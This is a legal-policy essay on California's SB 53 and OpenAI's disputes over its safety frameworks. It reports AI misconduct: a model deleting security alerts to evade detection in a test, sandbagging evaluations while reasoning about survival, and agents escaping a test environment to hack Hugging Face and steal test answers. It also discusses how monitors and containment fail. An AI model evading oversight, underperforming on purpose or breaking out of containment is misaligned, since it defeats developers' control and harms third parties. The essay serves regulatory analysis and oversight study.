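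"Truthful output" has a clear meaning for a question about a historical date, but not for a prediction of how someone will perform in a job they have never had. Suppose an employer whose managers used to undervalue women trains a hiring tool on their past decisions. Adjusting the women's scores would make the tool worse at predicting what those managers would have decided, but possibly better at predicting who will do the job well. Whether the adjustment makes the output less truthful depends on which of these counts as the truth.

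The FTC also does not consider false answers that result from technical limits to be violations in themselves. The European Commission has a similar exception for AI mistakes, but it applies only if the provider has warned users. The attorneys general reply that developers may eventually be able to prevent many of these errors, and that leaving them in would then be a design choice.

The claim to override state law has another problem. Under the FTC's own *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be able to avoid deception by making clear that it prioritizes goals its customers would not expect. The law firm Steptoe reads this as a way to comply with both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's. If a company can obey both by adding a prominent notice, the state is not forcing it to deceive anyone, and federal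 law has little conflict to resolve.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the vague wording would let officials put improper pressure on developers. The FTC can reply that it would punish undisclosed steering, not particular opinions, but its examples come mostly from one side of American politics.

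A policy statement does not bind courts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that courts have not allowed the FTC to take over a whole area of law from the states. In the 1980s, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC rule on consumer credit, but the FTC had written it to override state laws only where they directly conflicted with it. IAPP estimates that the FTC would need about seven years to make a comparable rule for AI. Until then, a company that ignores Colorado's law because of the policy statement would have to persuade a judge that the FTC is right.

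## Deception and autonomy of AI models under California's frontier AI law

In consumer law, a company is deceptive if it misleads people. California's frontier AI law also applies the word to AI models that mislead the company developing them. The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI replied that the safeguard at issue, from its own safety policy, applied only to models that could work alone for long periods.

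### A policy that the company must follow

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, each of which must publish a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

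The legislature let companies set their own thresholds and safeguards. One developer might call a model dangerous once it completes a simulated cyberattack, while another might wait until the model can break into a well-defended bank. Each developer must then follow the rules it set, so a sentence written by its safety team can become the legal test it has to meet.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The company chooses most of the content, but it must have a framework and follow it. Some press reports nonetheless describe such frameworks as voluntary. In July 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "a voluntary commitment by OpenAI, rather than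 a legal requirement". OpenAI could still dispute which of its documents the law makes binding, because it published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

A company may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Statements made in good faith are exempt if reasonable in the circumstances. The committee's analysis mentions no similar exemption for a company that breaks its framework after honestly misreading it.

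The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with these duties, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things:

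- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can easily get elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. The law does not define "meaningful" oversight, so a developer could face the same argument as a bank whose staff approve whatever the computer recommends.

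Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
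- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer, under certain conditions.

Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

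### Proving that a model deceived its developer

Under SB 53, deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. It is reportable only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

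OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes a test that shows how the conditions work. OpenAI placed the model in a simulated network and told it to retrieve a hidden piece of text without setting off too many alarms. The model set off too many, and OpenAI's software blocked it. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the text. After OpenAI closed this route, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

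Deleting alerts conceals information, so it is plausibly a deceptive technique. SB 53 does not define that term, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can have the intentions that people usually associate with deception. Apollo Research, which tested the same model for OpenAI, avoids part of this problem by looking for "covert action", in which an AI system strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important. Logs can prove that a model misrepresented something, but not that it did so strategically.

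The model's written reasoning can help show whether it meant to deceive. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly in tests of its abilities, and in some cases it had reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. But written reasoning may not reflect what caused the behaviour, so an experiment would be better evidence. A developer could repeat a task a hundred times with a visible monitor and a hundred times without one. If the model filed false reports only when it could see the monitor, an innocent mistake would be an unlikely explanation.

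The alerts in OpenAI's test belonged to an imaginary company, so the model did not use its technique against its developer. It would have done so if it had deleted OpenAI's own security logs during ordinary work, but an agent that deletes a customer's logs would not meet this condition. A model can also mislead its developer without subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a task. Access records and system logs should usually show whether the model subverted them.

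The exemption for evaluations is useful because companies would be less willing to look for deception if they had to report every test that found it. It is unclear how closely the behaviour must match what the test was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its simulation to see whether the model could evade detection, but it had not foreseen that the model would delete the alerts. A developer would say that a test of evasion covers the deletion, but a regulator could describe the test more narrowly. A test plan written before the experiment would be the best evidence of its intended scope.

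The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to prove because SB 53 gives no baseline. Suppose a company estimated the yearly probability of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 100,000, then raised the estimate to 1 in 10,000 after learning that the model had disabled a monitor. The estimated risk would be ten times as high but only 0.009 percentage points higher. The company, which produced both estimates, could cite the percentage-point figure to argue that the increase was not material.

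The reporting period also begins only when the developer discovers the incident. If a model hides its behaviour successfully, nobody has to report anything.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or by finding and exploiting important software flaws.

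OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. One test was a set of 15 simulated attacks. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of them, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI said it could not rule out a High level of capability and was taking a precautionary approach.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the protections OpenAI's framework requires for a model rated High include tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, and protections against the model behaving deceptively or unpredictably when the company uses it heavily for internal research. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said OpenAI did not appear to have put the last of these in place. It argued that the company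 had therefore broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI answered that a High cyber rating triggered these protections only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for a long time. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI had included this explanation in the system card, where it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that every internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards, however little autonomy the model had. It described the narrower reading as its "intended meaning" and promised to make that more explicit in future versions.

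Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

The safeguard's purpose partly supports OpenAI's narrower reading. OpenAI was worried that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research, and a model that loses track of its work after an hour would probably fail at either. But the narrower reading also removed a duty that OpenAI would have struggled to meet. It monitored internal use asynchronously, checking the model's actions afterwards, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework calls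 for.

A court would have to decide whether the note in the system card explained the framework or changed it. If the note changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version with a justification. If the note only explained the framework, the original wording must allow OpenAI's interpretation. Under California contract law, courts generally interpret uncertain language against the party that caused the uncertainty. A safety framework is not a contract, but the reason for the rule applies even more strongly when one party wrote the whole text. OpenAI could object that nobody should pay a penalty under an unclear rule, but this objection is weak because OpenAI wrote the rule.

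No court has considered the question. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### How OpenAI assessed long-range autonomy

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this kind of autonomy. The company relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through the command line. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

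Without a threshold, no score on TerminalBench could have shown that the model had too much autonomy. Command-line tasks are also only partly relevant, because a model may be good at repairing software but unable to pursue a plan for several days while people try to stop it.

The system card contains other evidence on both sides. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

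However, the security company Irregular found that the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers then had to restart it. It also solved none of the problems in a harder test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. These results would probably show autonomy if the term means persistence, but might not if it means working without human help.

OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not reliably measure it. Had OpenAI taken the same precaution with autonomy, its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards. SB 53 does not tell companies how to handle uncertainty, so this inconsistency is a breach only if it violates a commitment in the framework.

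### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased system.

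The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Comparing the incident with the four definitions suggests why.

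| Kind of incident | What happened at Hugging Face | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or modification of, model weights, causing death or injury | The agents stole test answers, and there were no reports of injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but there were no reports of harm on the required scale | Probably not |
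| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of injuries | No |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | The agents defeated OpenAI's containment by exploiting a flaw | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, has not materialised in the ordinary sense until harm on roughly that scale occurs. A regulator might argue that it can materialise without a full catastrophe, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the relevant kinds of conduct, and OpenAI's agents did both.

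There is a better argument under the definition of deception. The test environment was one of OpenAI's controls, and the agents subverted it. The exemption for evaluations would probably not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack and had not asked them to escape or attack a real company. An unsupervised attack that lasted for days is also fair evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

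The main obstacle is the word "deceptive". Exploiting a software flaw is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone. Proof that the agents had disguised their activity from OpenAI would overcome this obstacle. It isn't enough that nobody noticed them, because the attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape. Under this definition, a developer may have to report a model that escapes by fooling its monitors but not one that escapes openly while nobody is watching, even if both then do the same things.

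The definition about loss of control fits the incident best, but the incident does not meet its harm requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

### Whether the models had reached "Critical"

SB 53 could still apply to the incident through OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, whose highest level of danger is "Critical". According to Nolan, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

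Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to meet this definition. Johnston pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. But he also thought this could be disputed, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and those used at Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say whether it considered the models Critical.

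The consequences of reaching this level are also open to interpretation. The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Calvin took this to mean that the safeguards must be in place before development continues. The literal wording requires OpenAI only to specify them, so it could resume work after writing a sufficiently demanding plan.

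The incident also weakened OpenAI's argument from February. The company had rated GPT-5.6 as High, and agents that attack a target for days seem to have long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI might reply that an attack by hundreds of agents working together does not show that any one of them could work alone for that long, or that the safeguards apply to heavy internal use and not to a test. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the question needed no further investigation.

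In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical in cybersecurity. The rating did not settle the earlier argument, because Astra was a newer model.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint that month required less interpretation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had said it would assess each new model for the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of control, and assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

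OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework contains no assessment for loss of control, so it cannot substitute for the missing tier for that risk.

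OpenAI could argue that it promised to assign tiers, not to publish them. SB 53 weakens this defence because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. If a tier is one of those results, OpenAI would need to explain why it left the tier out. The law lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must generally describe what they removed and why.

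This complaint is much easier to judge than the one about autonomy because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. The stakes are small, though, since three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

### OpenAI's proposal and the state's lawsuit

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It suggested requiring developers to monitor frontier models for possible serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI also wanted states to adopt compatible rules that could later become the basis for a national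 standard.

A general duty to monitor would apply even to a company that promised very little in its framework. But an escape like the one in July would still not be reportable unless the legislature also widened the definition of an incident. No such amendment was known as of early December 2026.

Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

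The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. Some allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how securely it tested its models.

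The general laws suit the facts better. To prove a public nuisance in California, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. It does not have to prove more than 50 casualties or that a model deceived anyone. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements to the public, whether or not they concern catastrophic risk. The state is asking for civil penalties and a court order to end the alleged nuisance.

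This approach is also uncertain because judges have more experience with nuisances such as pollution than with escaped software, and OpenAI may argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a public right. The state has already argued that anything connected to the internet could be at risk. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

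According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53's reporting system might never have revealed this, because a developer has no duty to report a loss of control that injured nobody and did not meet one of the other definitions. The attorney general still considers OpenAI's answers inadequate and says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

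The public cannot easily find out whether any developer has reported a critical safety incident. The statute, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries, but the information in them will be anonymised and combined, so readers may not learn which company had which incident.

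### The case for and against self-written tests

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach behind SB 53. Because companies have much of the technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose evidence that the government can then verify. Officials can learn about the risks this way without having to settle on a test too early. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

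Speed is the clearest advantage. OpenAI repeatedly added to its simulated attacks as its models improved, without needing a legislature to approve each new scenario. The company could also publish a framework with four risk categories five months after SB 53 took effect. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards on high-risk systems.

Verification is weaker because the legislature removed the independent audits, so outsiders depend mostly on what companies publish. The Midas Project could find the missing tiers because OpenAI had made a specific promise, but it could not itself test the long-range autonomy of the version of GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI used internally.

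Holding developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a published set of eight-hour tasks, and another promises them for models with "significant autonomy". Each then releases, without the safeguards, a model that completes 60% of the tasks. The first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that completing 60% of the tasks does not show significant autonomy. The first developer's lawyers will probably recommend the second's wording when the framework is next revised.

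Other pressures work against this. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for measurable tiers, and a company with customers in both the EU and California may prefer one set. A vague framework can also embarrass a company, as OpenAI found in February. Neither pressure has much effect on a developer that has not signed the code and does not mind criticism.

California could reduce the advantage of vague wording without writing the tests itself. It could require each framework to name the measurement and threshold that trigger each safeguard, and make companies treat the threshold as met when they have no reliable measurement. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed either a proper test of long-range autonomy or the disputed safeguards before it used GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company. The rule would also discourage companies from promising safeguards for abilities that nobody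 can yet measure, so some might leave those abilities out of their frameworks unless the state listed the ones they had to cover.
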